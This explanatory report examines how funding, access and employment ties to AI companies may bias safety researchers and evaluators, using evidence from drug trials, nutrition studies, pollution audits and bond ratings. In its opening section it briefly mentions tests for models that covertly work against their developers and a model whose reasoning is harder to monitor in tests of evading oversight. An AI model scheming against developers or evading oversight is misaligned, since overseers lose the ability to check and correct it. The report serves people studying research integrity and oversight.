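# Does funding from AI companies bias safety researchers, and which kinds of technical work are most exposed?

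## What ties safety researchers to AI companies, and when is a tie a conflict of interest?

AI safety researchers study how AI systems could cause harm and how to prevent it. By a rough count, only about 600 people worked full time in 2025 on the technical side, which involves testing AI models, examining their inner workings and training them to behave well. Many of them draw a salary from AI companies, meaning the firms that develop the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Others work at nonprofits and universities but need those companies' models, computing power or money for their research. Critics suspect that this dependence skews what researchers study, find and publish. This may be much truer of some kinds of safety work than others.

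Suppose an AI company pays a small team to test a new model and gives it access two weeks before release. That would be normal, according to Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, a group that studies what AI systems can do. He said in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that testers usually get 10 to 14 days. With a week left, the team finds that the model will help with a dangerous task if the user words the request in a certain way. The team could report a serious flaw, and the company might postpone the launch, or it could report a weakness that deserves further study. Nobody could easily prove the milder description wrong because, as Alex Mallen of the nonprofit Redwood Research told NPR, it is very hard to know how much such results mean outside the exact settings of the test. The company will pick the testers for its next model, and the team's hope of being chosen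 could affect how it describes the finding, even if it falsifies nothing.

### Four kinds of safety work

The team in this example does evaluation, which means testing what a model can do, how it tends to behave, or whether its safeguards hold. Companies run evaluations themselves and also bring in outside evaluators, which are separate organisations that test a model or assess a company's safety practices. For instance, METR measures the length of tasks a model can finish on its own, SecureBio tests models for knowledge of dangerous biology, and Apollo Research looks for models that covertly work against their developers. A bad result can lead a company to add safeguards or delay a release.

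Interpretability research studies how a model's internal activity produces its behaviour. For example, young researchers on a programme run by Anthropic built and released a method that partly reconstructs the internal steps a model takes to reach a particular output. Alignment training aims to make a model act as its developers and users intend, so the people who do it work on the product itself. Monitorability research studies how well people can tell from a model's written reasoning what it is doing and why. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and companies have relied on reading it, but this may be getting harder. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, OpenAI said that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, which it launched in September 2026, was harder to monitor than its predecessor's in tests of the model's ability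 to evade oversight.

These categories overlap, because the same people can assess a product and help improve it. Goodfire, an interpretability firm, was one of four outside assessors OpenAI named in November 2026. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Goodfire's researchers will analyse models during training to help with debugging and alignment, mainly for OpenAI's own research staff, though the firm will also publish its findings.

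### Why the companies pay for so much of it

Universities laid the foundations of modern AI, but AI companies and well-funded nonprofits increasingly do the safety research, as Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* recounts. The most obvious reason is cost. Training a leading model in 2025 took more than 100,000 specialised chips, hundreds of millions of dollars in computing and a team of expensive engineers. Adam Gleave, the founder of the nonprofit FAR.AI, told Transformer that academic computer science has no structure to support that. Most safety research costs far less because it does not involve training a leading model from scratch, but Anthropic still gives each researcher on its fellowship about $15,000 a month for computing, which is a lot for a university group.

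Access is harder to replace than money. Before release, a model exists only on the company's systems, and some tests are close to impossible elsewhere. For example, OpenAI wanted to know how dangerous a malicious user could make gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and modify, by training it further. *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that the company ran those experiments itself and asked outsiders to review the methods and results, because few organisations beyond the major AI companies have the infrastructure and skill to repeat them. OpenAI has an obvious interest in saying so, but the costs make the claim believable. NPR reported in the autumn of 2026 that no law obliges a company to let outside evaluators in. The European Union's AI Act only recommends it. Testing before release therefore happens largely on terms that the company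 accepts, and often at its expense.

Experienced evaluators are scarce, although many beginners want to enter the field. Applications to MATS, a programme that pairs early-career researchers with mentors, rose roughly twentyfold in three years. Andrew Freedman, who runs a nonprofit that campaigns for independent checks on AI companies, told NPR that the evaluation field consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide. Robin Bloomfield, a British specialist in systems assurance who has also worked in nuclear safety, added that anyone with the right expertise will probably have come into contact with the companies at some point in their career.

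### The ties

Employment is the closest tie because it usually brings shares as well as a salary. Anthropic had 5,300 employees when it went public in late 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, and many of them will become millionaires as they sell their stock, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. Many cannot sell or give away most of their shares until the following spring, so for some months their wealth will depend on the company's reputation.

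AI companies may pay the outside evaluators who test their models. OpenAI offers all its outside assessors compensation, either as direct payment or as credit towards the cost of using its models, and some decline it. The company says that no payment depends on the result. That rules out paying for a favourable result, but evaluators may still hope to be hired again, and they may have other business with the company. For example, Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture to supply its first embedded evaluators, outsiders with access close to that of an employee, while another part of Accenture was already working with Anthropic to promote its AI tools to businesses.

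Grants can put more distance between the company and the researcher. In February 2026 OpenAI gave $7.5 million to the Alignment Project, a fund for independent research created by the UK government's AI Security Institute. Capacity's *OpenAI and Microsoft boost UK AI Alignment Project* (2026) reported that this grant, with Microsoft's contribution, brought the fund to more than £27 million. OpenAI's share is about a fifth of the fund, which was already supporting 60 projects in eight countries.

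Fellowships tie researchers to a company more closely. The one that OpenAI (2026) announced in April gives outside researchers a monthly stipend, computing and an OpenAI mentor for about five months, but no access to the company's internal systems. Anthropic's programme has taken more than 200 fellows since early 2025, and a job notice for its 2026 cohorts listed a stipend of $3,850 a week. Anthropic's mentors pitch project ideas, and fellows choose among them and shape the project with their mentor. This lets the company influence which questions fellows study, even if fellows can report whatever they find.

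Many fellows stand to gain more from a future job than from the fellowship itself. Over 35% of past Anthropic fellows went on to work full time on AI safety at the company. Anthropic also says it has helped many more into safety jobs elsewhere, so the programme is not only a recruiting channel. But a fellow who hopes to join Anthropic has a reason to impress the people whose model they may be criticising.

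Free access to models and computing can tie an organisation to AI companies even if it refuses their money. METR takes no other payment from AI companies, yet it has disclosed that its work with unreleased models and its free use of the companies' products "incentivize[s] a cordial relationship with AI companies".

Donations from people who hold company shares are the least visible of these ties, and they may soon be among the largest. Coefficient Giving, a big funder of AI safety work among other causes, grew out of the fortune of Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder who invested early in Anthropic. The couple have since moved that stake into a nonprofit, and Moskovitz says they draw no personal benefit from it. Donations from Anthropic's own staff may come to matter more. UA.News' *Anthropic's IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity* relays a TechCrunch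 estimate that employees have pledged shares worth about $23 billion to charity and that the company's matching gifts could add about $53 billion. Those sums cover every kind of cause and depend on the share price and on employees keeping their pledges, but TechCrunch's interviews pointed to AI safety research as a likely beneficiary. A research group could then refuse all money from Anthropic and still have a budget that rises and falls with Anthropic's share price.

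Finally, the field is small, and people in it know one another. METR rents space in Constellation, a shared research centre in Berkeley that also hosts some AI company staff, and OpenAI offers its fellows desks there. METR has also disclosed that some people working on one of its evaluations had close personal relationships with AI company staff. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Coefficient Giving, is married to Daniela Amodei, a co-founder of Anthropic and the sister of its chief executive.

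### From tie to conflict of interest

People in medicine have argued about such ties for decades, and their definition of a conflict of interest works well in other fields. The National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest* divides it into three parts. A primary interest is whatever the professional role exists to serve, such as the integrity of research. A secondary interest is something else the person wants, such as money, promotion, recognition, or favours for friends and family. The conflict is a set of circumstances that creates a risk that the secondary interest will unduly influence judgement about the primary one.

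On this definition, a conflict exists whether or not it sways anyone. Saying that a researcher has one describes their situation and implies nothing about their honesty. People who hear the term as an accusation tend to reply that others should look at their record or the quality of the work. The National Academies give two reasons why that isn't enough. Outsiders can rarely reconstruct someone's motives, because research consists of many small decisions, and people competent to judge the work may not be able to do so until the damage is done. A sincere denial may also be wrong, because the social science that the National Academies cite suggests that even small gifts can influence decisions and that people may not notice the influence.

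A tie is a conflict of interest only if it gives the researcher a stake in the particular judgement they are making. A researcher who owns Anthropic shares has a stake in a safety test of an Anthropic model, and also in a test of a Google model, where they stand to gain from bad results. A mathematician whose grant comes from a pool to which OpenAI contributed a fifth may have no significant stake. The National Academies accept that deciding how large a stake is too large takes judgement, and institutions set different limits. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) requires staff who investigate grants to list relatives, romantic partners, close friends, former employers and mentors wherever these might overlap with their work. The legal team then decides which entries matter, and the remedies range from telling the other approvers to full recusal. The policy covers "perceived" conflicts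 as well as actual ones, a distinction the National Academies find confusing because it suggests that a conflict becomes real only once it has swayed someone's judgement.

Bias is a systematic shift in what researchers study, find or report. A conflict of interest creates a risk of bias but does not prove that bias occurred. Researchers usually look for bias from money by measuring a funding effect, the difference between the results of industry-funded studies and other studies. Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* that medical studies funded by drug and device makers routinely report better results for treatments than other studies do. Even a clear funding effect does not show that anybody altered a finding, because a company can produce the same pattern by funding researchers who already lean its way and not interfering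 with their work.

Arguments about AI safety research often conflate three claims that need different evidence: that a tie exists, that it creates an incentive, and that it changed a result. In a viral post in September 2026, for example, the writer Kevin Bass traced a path from Moskovitz's Anthropic shares through his philanthropy to METR, and suggested that this explained METR's "curiously positive" reviews of Anthropic. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic's AI safety watchdog conflicted* covered the post without verifying it. Documents can settle whether a tie exists. But even if every link in the chain held, it would be evidence of a tie and perhaps of an incentive, and would not show that METR would have written anything different with other donors.

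A company's incentives depend on which findings benefit it, and alarming findings may do so as well as reassuring ones. Most critics assume that companies want good news about safety. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, a think tank, told Tom's Hardware that many of the companies' warnings about AI are sincere, but that commercial motives also matter a great deal now that cheaper rivals, many of them Chinese, threaten their position. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, published on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander rejects the stronger theory that the warnings are a corporate plot. He cites a survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics without company ties, in which over half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something comparably bad. His reply is fair when applied to the danger of AI in general, but it has little bearing on a test of one company's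 model a week before launch, when a finding of danger would cost that company money.

People can resist even a large financial incentive. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement, although refusing could have cost him about $2 million in shares. His case doesn't show how many people do so, because someone who softens or drops a criticism leaves no record of it.

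The team with a week to go is tied to the company by its current contract and has an incentive in the prospect of another. Nobody could tell from reading the report whether these changed it. The cleanest check would be to give the same model, for the same two weeks, to a second team with no future business at stake, but this would need the company's agreement because it decides who gets the model.

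## How can a financial tie change what gets reported?

A team testing a model two weeks before launch makes dozens of small decisions before anyone reads its report, and a financial tie to the company could affect any of them. Few would look suspicious, because an honest researcher could have made the same choices for good reasons.

### Where influence can enter a study

The company may influence the work before it starts by choosing the research question. If it asks only whether the model helps with biological weapons, the team probably won't find out that the model deceives its users. Other industries have paid for research that draws attention away from their products. Bak-Coleman and colleagues cite Coca-Cola, which funds studies of the link between inactivity and obesity. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (2018) mentions that the tobacco industry's research council supported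 a noted asbestos researcher. Asbestos does cause lung cancer, so such research can be sound and useful and still help a cigarette company.

Next, the team designs its test, and its choices can greatly change the conclusion. In a study of crowd-sourced fact-checks, Twitter (now X) measured how far engagement with a misleading post fell after a note appeared on it, and found a meaningful effect. But most of the sharing had already happened by then, so measuring all the sharing, before and after the note, would have led to a very different conclusion. An evaluator makes similar choices when deciding how many versions of a dangerous request to try, or whether to test the model with its safeguards switched off.

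Effort matters in safety testing because the team is looking for something that may not be there. A team that has found nothing by the eighth day can stop and truthfully say so. If it finds a flaw that day, it will probably spend the remaining time checking whether the flaw is real. Checking is good practice, but a team that double-checks only its bad results will end up with fewer of them. *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) cites psychological research suggesting that people often give extra scrutiny to evidence against the conclusion they want.

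During the analysis, researchers decide how strong a result must be to count. Meta's own study of Facebook's benefits for well-being used a lenient threshold of p < 0.1. A study of the 2020 US election by Meta and academics used a stricter one that corrected for the number of outcomes tested. In that study, leaving the platform appeared to reduce votes for Donald Trump by 2.6%. This result was significant before the correction (p = 0.015) but not after it (p = 0.076), though even the corrected value would have met the well-being study's threshold. Such a correction is sensible when a study tests many outcomes, but Bak-Coleman and colleagues worry that Meta applied a looser standard to benefits than to harms.

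The wording can then change what readers take from a result. In one trial of the antidepressant fluoxetine, the main comparison with a placebo was not statistically significant, yet the published article called the drug's effect "significantly more marked". *The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases on the apparent efficacy* (de Vries, Roest and colleagues, 2018) found several antidepressant papers with conclusions like this. The AI team could do something similar, with less risk of anyone noticing, by calling its finding a weakness that deserves further study.

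A financial tie can also affect whether a study is published at all. Facebook employees published a study in which hate speech fell after the company banned several key accounts. Bak-Coleman and colleagues know of no published Facebook study of an intervention that failed, and they doubt that the company succeeded on its first attempt.

Finally, the company chooses how to use the report. It might quote a single reassuring sentence in its system card, the document that describes a new model's tests and risks, and many people would read only that sentence. Favorable results may also spread further without the company's help. Other researchers cited positive antidepressant trials about three times as often as negative ones, according to de Vries and colleagues.

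### Orders and self-censorship

A financial tie can affect these decisions in four main ways, the most obvious being a direct order from management. Technology companies usually require their scientists to sign non-disclosure agreements and get approval before publishing. Four Meta employees gave the US Congress internal documents to support their claim that the company hid research on risks to children. They said that Meta deleted and edited evidence, and that its lawyers advised researchers not to collect sensitive data on children who used its virtual reality devices. Meta replied that any such deletions would have been to protect minors' privacy. If the employees are right, Meta influenced the research both before and after the data were collected.

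A company can influence what researchers report without giving an order if they can guess what would upset it. *Industrial Limitations on Academic Freedom in Computer Science* (2022) describes a "chilling effect" from the power companies can hold over individual academic careers. Access can have the same effect as money. Bak-Coleman and colleagues point out that some social media researchers use a platform's official data feed and also collect public posts with their own tools. They may hesitate to publish what they collected themselves for fear of losing the feed. An evaluator that hopes to test an AI company's next model is in a similar position. If its contract allowed it to drop a project without comment, it might do that instead of publishing unfavorable results.

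Auditors have long worked under this kind of pressure, because American companies choose and pay the firms that check their accounts. Moore and colleagues report that a company is more likely to change auditors after a critical report. Even if a large accounting firm can afford to lose one client, the partner in charge of that client may not be able to. The same may be true of a large consulting firm that evaluates AI models. But Moore and colleagues accept that there is only indirect evidence that the fear of dismissal makes audits worse, and findings are mixed on whether large consulting fees do.

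Researchers who censor themselves know what they left out. They might admit it in a confidential survey, or after they have left the field.

### Unconscious bias

Moore and colleagues think deliberate corruption is probably the exception among auditors and unconscious bias is far more common. They use the term "moral seduction" for the way small pressures build up until a professional is slanting conclusions without realising it. They illustrate it with a hypothetical account of how the accounting firm Arthur Andersen came to approve the accounts of the energy company Enron before Enron collapsed. In the first year, the auditor accepts a questionable practice. The next year, the auditor accepts something slightly worse, because objecting would mean admitting that the earlier decision was wrong. By the third year the auditor is approving a clear violation, and by the fourth the auditor and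 client are covering it up together. An AI evaluator could easily take the early steps in this sequence. An evaluator that has described a safeguard as adequate for one model would find it awkward to call the same safeguard inadequate for the next.

They also cite evidence that people are more willing to approve someone else's biased proposal than to make one themselves. Asking outsiders to review a company's own tests, as OpenAI did for gpt-oss, would then be riskier than letting them run their own.

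Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, tested some of these ideas on 139 auditors from one of the four biggest accounting firms. Each auditor read five invented cases in which the accounting rules gave no clear answer. The researchers told half that the company in the case had hired them, and the other half that they were working for an outside investor. Those working for the company approved its accounting 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those working for the investor.

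The difference is modest and only just statistically significant. When the auditors gave their own valuations, those working for the company were again more generous, but that difference could have been due to chance. Whether they valued the items before or after judging the company's figures made no significant difference, which counts a little against the idea that reviewing someone else's work is riskier. Still, no real money or client was at stake, and the auditors had reason to be careful. All of them had recently moved from Arthur Andersen after its conviction for obstructing justice, and they had just signed a consent form titled "Auditor independence and bias".

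Another of their experiments tested whether people could put a bias aside when they were paid to do so. The 112 participants, mostly young adults, played buyers, sellers and their agents in the sale of a company. After advising their own side, the agents privately estimated the company's value and earned extra money if they came close to a neutral expert panel's valuation, which was $14 million. On average, sellers' agents estimated $17.6 million and buyers' agents $9.8 million. The buyers' agents thought their role had lowered their estimates by about $130,000, but those estimates averaged $4.2 million below the experts' valuation.

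The agents' private estimates did not differ significantly according to whether they received a fixed fee, a payment tied to the sale price, or a chance of more business from their client. This suggests that taking someone's side may be enough to bias a person's judgement. If so, an evaluator that refuses a company's money could still favour the company after working closely with its staff. But each combination of role and pay had only about nine agents, so the experiment could easily have missed an effect of money. The agents were also open advocates for one side from the start, which evaluators are not supposed to be.

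Pay seemed to affect what agents told their clients. Only 17% of agents hoping for more business accepted the client's valuation unchanged, compared with about half of the other agents. Most of the changes they suggested moved the price further in the client's favour.

Unconscious bias is hard to prove in a particular case. At hearings on auditor independence in 2000, American regulators looked for an email or memo that would show deliberate bias. The accounting industry replied that there was no evidence that consulting work had tainted a single audit. Moore and colleagues answer that people who don't know they are biased will never write such a memo. That is a fair reply, but the lack of a memo isn't evidence of bias either, so researchers have to look for a funding effect across many reports.

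### Selection

A field can also become biased without any researcher changing their mind or softening their claims. *Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (Holman and Bruner, 2017) describes how this happened with drugs for irregular heartbeats. In the late 1970s, many cardiologists hoped that suppressing irregular heartbeats would prevent heart attacks. Bernard Lown of Harvard, who had proposed the idea, warned that the drugs could sometimes make the problem worse. His group judged the drugs by whether patients survived, which took years to find out. Joel Morganroth and Robert Winkle instead measured whether heartbeats became more regular, which took days or weeks and made the drugs look better.

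Drug companies funded two researchers, Morganroth and Winkle. When Winkle found signs of deadly side effects and began testing the drugs more rigorously, the companies cancelled his contracts. Morganroth kept his funding, published a lot and joined panels that advised the US drug regulator. He could honestly say that the money had not changed his views, because he held them before the companies paid him. But the funding helped make his method standard. In 1989 a large trial showed that the drugs increased deaths, and by one estimate they had killed tens of thousands of people or more.

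Money might still have influenced these researchers in ways they didn't notice. To rule that out, Holman and Bruner built a computer simulation of 20 researchers who respond rationally to evidence and whose judgement funding cannot affect. The researchers compare a treatment that works 50% of the time with one that works 45% of the time. They use different methods, so the worse treatment looks better to some of them. A company then funds researchers whose methods make the worse treatment look especially good. The funding lets them run more experiments, whose results influence their colleagues, and train more of the newcomers, who copy their methods. Even a small amount of funding made the group less likely to settle on the better treatment.

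Independent funding made things worse if it went to the most productive researchers, because some of them were productive only because of the company's money. Independent funding helped if the funder ignored work the company had paid for. The company had no one to favour if all the researchers used the same methods.

AI companies could have a similar effect by hiring. People who think nobody should build more powerful models are unlikely to apply to Anthropic, while those who think the risks are manageable may get jobs there and, with plenty of computing and early access to models, publish more than the critics can. AI evaluation also leaves plenty of room for selection, because experts disagree about how to test models and what the results mean. Such choices aren't always harmful, since a company may favour researchers because their methods are better. *Industry Influence in High-Profile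 Social Media Research* (2026) warns that selective support can bias research on social media too.

### How much is a clean report worth?

Readers can rarely tell whether any of this affected a particular report, but they can work out how much it would matter. Suppose 30% of new models have a serious flaw, and evaluators test each model once. An adverse report says the model has a serious flaw, and a clean report says the evaluators found none. The test leads to an adverse report on 80% of flawed models and, by mistake, on 10% of sound ones.

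Out of 1,000 models, 300 are flawed. The test flags 240 of them, along with 70 of the 700 sound models. That makes 310 adverse reports, of which 77% are right. The other 690 models get clean reports, but 60 of them are flawed, so a model with a clean report still has an 8.7% chance of a serious flaw.

Now suppose that evaluators soften half of the adverse reports until they read like clean ones. Readers see 845 clean reports, 180 of them about flawed models, so the chance of a flaw after a clean report rises to 21%. The remaining adverse reports are as reliable as before, so readers can learn little about whether to trust an evaluator's clean reports from its good record on the problems it reports.

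If evaluators withhold those 155 adverse reports instead of softening them, clean reports are still just as informative. The table shows the chance that a model has a serious flaw in each case.

| What the reader sees | Every result reported honestly | Half of adverse reports softened | Half of adverse reports withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adverse report | 77% | 77% | 77% |
| Clean report | 8.7% | 21% | 8.7% |
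| No report, though the reader knows of a test | Does not occur | Does not occur | 77% |

Silence is as alarming as an adverse report only to a reader who knows that a test took place. A reader who doesn't know this would still put the chance of a flaw at 30%. If evaluators tested a random half of all models and readers didn't know which, silence would raise their estimate only to about 36%.

People may not be suspicious enough even when they know someone is withholding information. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, ran a laboratory game in which one player chose whether to reveal private information to another. Senders tended to reveal good news and hide bad news, and many receivers weren't suspicious enough when they were told nothing, unless they got repeated feedback.

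The example assumes that a softened report looks like a clean one, that evaluators publish all their genuinely clean reports, and that they are equally likely to soften any adverse report. The last assumption is doubtful because a grave finding may be harder to play down than a mild one. Suppose that 100 of the 300 flaws are grave, that the test catches 80% of both kinds, and that evaluators never soften a grave finding but soften half of all other adverse reports. After a clean report, there is then a 17% chance of some serious flaw but only a 2.5% chance of a grave one, compared with 7% if they softened grave findings as often as the rest. Grave flaws would also account for 41% of adverse reports instead of 26%. But grave findings do a company the most harm, so the pressure to soften them may be greatest, and clean reports would then be least reliable about grave flaws.

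Both softening and withholding have happened on a large scale in medicine. De Vries and colleagues compared the US drug regulator's records of 105 antidepressant trials with what appeared in journals. The regulator considered 52 of the trials negative or questionable. Of these, 27 were never published, and journal articles made another 10 look positive by leaving out unfavourable outcomes or changing the main outcome. Five more had summaries claiming that the drug worked, and only four said plainly that it had done no better than a placebo. Publicly funded researchers also leave results unpublished. Of 55 psychotherapy trials funded by the US National Institutes of Health, 13 were never published, and these had found much weaker effects than the published ones.

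Outsiders could count the missing antidepressant trials because companies must register with the regulator every trial they intend to use to get a drug approved. Rules on registering trials and reporting their results became stricter in the 2000s, and reporting has since improved. Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022), in *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, found that journals accurately reported 11% of negative trials of older antidepressants and 47% of those of newer ones. The 47% figure comes from only 15 trials. Five of the eight that journals didn't report accurately tested one drug, vilazodone, and none of those five was published.

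## What happened to findings in other fields when industry paid?

Medical researchers have looked for funding effects since the mid-1990s. Most published trial reports list their funders, and trials of similar drugs tend to measure similar things, so researchers can sort trials by funder and compare the results. There are now hundreds of such comparisons, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*. It is easier to tell cause from coincidence in auditing and credit rating, where the way of paying changed while the job stayed the same.

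### Drug trials

In 2017 Cochrane, which reviews medical evidence, published *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* by Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues. The review covers 75 papers that together compared more than 8,000 trials of drugs and medical devices. In the pooled results, industry-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as others to find that the sponsor's product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37). If half of independent studies had favourable results, about 64% of sponsored ones would. Sponsored studies were also 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51).

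The reviewers rated the evidence on whether products worked as moderate quality and the evidence on conclusions as low quality. Only four papers covered harms, too few to show whether sponsorship made any difference. This gap limits how well the research applies to AI, because safety evaluators look for harms.

Weaker methods don't explain the funding effect. Sponsored studies did about as well as others at randomly assigning patients to treatments, hiding the assignments from the people who enrolled patients, and keeping track of patients who dropped out. They did better at blinding, which keeps patients or researchers from knowing who got which treatment.

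These standard measures check how well a trial was run, but the company may have chosen a comparison that favours its product. Suppose it tests its new painkiller against too low a dose of a rival's drug. Even if it randomises and blinds the trial perfectly, the new drug will look better than it should. Leaving unfavourable trials unpublished, as often happened with antidepressants, also wouldn't lower the quality of the published ones. The review also found some sign of slanted wording, since results and conclusions agreed less often in sponsored studies than in others (a ratio of 0.83, from six papers).

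Selective reporting of outcomes, one of the standard measures, should detect some of this, but it is hard to judge from a published article alone. The James Lind Library describes how Chan and colleagues addressed this in 2004 by comparing 274 trial plans, which researchers had submitted to a Danish ethics committee in the 1990s, with the later publications. Whether researchers reported an outcome was related to its statistical significance. Those researchers denied suppressing any data, despite clear evidence that they had.

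A more innocent explanation for the funding effect is that companies pay for trials of drugs they already have good reason to believe in. Oostrom (2024), in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, controlled for this by comparing psychiatric trials that tested the same drugs against each other but had different sponsors. For example, Wyeth made the antidepressant Effexor and was the only funder of 14 trials that compared it with Prozac. ScienceBlog reported that Effexor did better in 12 of those, but in only one of three trials with other funding. Three trials are too few to prove much, but across Oostrom's whole dataset a drug looked substantially more effective when its manufacturer was the sponsor. Differences in dosage, trial length and patients explained little of this. Publication bias explained much more, and Oostrom thinks registering trials in advance may help.

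Sharing the cost with other funders may weaken the effect. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* includes 409 trials with industry money. The results favoured the sponsor in 92% of the trials that industry funded alone and in 80% of those that also had other funders. But researchers may cite encouraging trials more, which would push both figures up, and companies may prefer to share the cost of trials that look less promising, which would lower the second figure.

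### Soft drinks, juice and milk

Lesser, Ebbeling and colleagues (2007), in *Relationship between Funding Source and Conclusion among Nutrition-Related Scientific Articles*, made a similar comparison for three kinds of drink. They collected 206 articles from 1999 to 2003, of which 111 declared a sponsor. Two of them judged each article's conclusion without knowing who had paid for it, and another classified the sponsors without knowing the conclusions. They mainly compared 24 articles funded entirely by industry with 52 that had no industry money.

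The difference was clearest among intervention studies, in most of which people consumed the drink and researchers measured what happened. None of the 16 industry-funded studies reached an unfavourable conclusion, compared with 7 of the 19 others, or 37% (Katan, 2007, *Does Industry Sponsorship Undermine the Integrity of Nutrition Research?*).

Across all article types, the odds of a favourable rather than an unfavourable conclusion were 7.61 times as high with industry funding. This makes the difference sound larger than it is, because odds can differ much more than probabilities do. Among the intervention studies, all 16 industry-funded ones avoided an unfavourable conclusion, compared with 12 of the other 19, so industry-funded studies were about 1.6 times as likely to avoid one. The 7.61 figure is also very uncertain, with a confidence interval of 1.27 to 45.73.

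The small sample is the study's main weakness. Nearly half the articles didn't declare a sponsor, and the articles varied too much for the team to compare their quality. So the study can't show whether companies influenced the research or funded projects that were likely to turn out well.

Lesser and colleagues also respond to the objection that every researcher is biased in some way. One scientist may build a career on a theory and another on debunking it, so these biases tend to cancel out in a large field. Financial biases don't cancel out if the sponsors all want the same answer. Sponsors sometimes want different answers, and the team found one article whose sponsor stood to gain from its unfavorable findings about a competitor's product. AI companies that paid for tests of each other's models might offset one another's biases in this way, but that wouldn't happen if each company paid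 for tests of its own model.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

In all of these studies, the companies chose what to fund. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues instead randomized the financial arrangements. They worked with the environmental regulator in Gujarat, an industrial state in India, where since 1996 highly polluting plants have had to submit a yearly report from an outside auditor.

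The system had strong formal safeguards. An audit firm could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports. But the plants chose their auditors and paid them about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind, cost about 40,000. Many auditors were probably not taking all the readings they reported.

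The researchers hired independent technical staff to measure pollution again at some of the plants the auditors had checked. For particulate matter, which includes soot and dust, auditors had reported 93% of plants as within the legal limit, but 59% exceeded it in the repeat measurements. Almost three quarters of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, where they would be unlikely to attract attention, compared with 19% of the repeat readings. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit.

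The researchers randomly assigned about half of the experiment's 473 plants to a new system, which ran for two years and differed from the old one in four ways.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | The plant chose | The researchers assigned auditors at random |
| Payment | The plant paid a price it had negotiated | A central pool paid a fixed 45,000 rupees in the first year |
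| Re-checks | Auditors faced very little oversight | Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of readings without warning |
| Pay for accuracy | None | From the second year, the more accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000 |

Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading was within the limit. The plants then polluted less, presumably because they expected the regulator to learn the truth. Average pollution fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because of cuts at the dirtiest plants. Part of this difference comes from a few extreme readings at plants under the old system, and capping the top 1% of readings shrinks the difference to 0.11.

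The experiment can't show how much better the audits would have been if only the payer had changed, because the first three parts of the new system started together. Duflo and colleagues argue that some of these parts would do little alone. If a central pool paid but plants still chose their auditors, the plants could look for lenient ones. Higher pay without re-checks might not help much, because a plant could still pay its auditor on the side, especially if it had picked the auditor. Re-checks might not be enough if plants did the hiring, because a reputation for leniency would still bring auditors business.

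Auditors began to be paid for accuracy a year after the other changes started, which gives some idea of the payments' separate effect. Reported pollution at plants under the new system had been falling, then jumped by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other plants when the payments began. This suggests that the payments made auditors more honest, but the researchers didn't randomise the timing, so something else may have changed at the same time. There is also tentative evidence that surprise re-checks worked. After one of an audit firm's clients under the old system was re-checked, the firm became more accurate at plants under that system.

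In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firms reported more pollution at plants under the new one. This made it less likely that the new system had simply attracted better auditors. The firms could evidently produce honest reports, and did so more often when it was in their financial interest.

This is the strongest evidence from any of these fields that financial arrangements can change findings. But much of what the auditors did was fabrication, whereas Moore and colleagues think bias among accountants is more often unconscious. The reform might do less to correct evaluators who sincerely believe their generous judgements.

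### Bond ratings

Credit rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay its debts, and today the borrower often pays for the rating. Moody's started charging companies for rating their bonds in 1970, but Standard & Poor's (S&P) charged investors until July 1974. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978, to see what happened when S&P also switched to charging the companies.

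Before the change, Moody's ratings were higher than S&P's. Afterwards, S&P's ratings rose until the two no longer differed. The average rise was about 20% of a rating category, equivalent to one bond in five moving up a full category. This cut the interest rate that companies paid by around 0.1 percentage points, a saving that Jiang and colleagues put at $51,000 a year in 1974.

A general improvement in the bond market wouldn't explain this, because it should have raised Moody's ratings too. S&P's ratings also rose only for bonds that were likely to bring in higher fees, or whose lower credit quality gave their issuers more to gain from a better rating. Both patterns suggest that the fees were the cause, though the study covers only one change at one agency.

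The higher ratings may not have been less accurate, however. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) found that after agencies started charging issuers, they became better at predicting defaults relative to agencies that charged investors. S&P may have been too harsh before 1974, perhaps because companies shared less information with it when they weren't its customers. Jiang and colleagues' comparison with Moody's shows that ratings moved in the payer's favour, but it can't establish whether they became less accurate.

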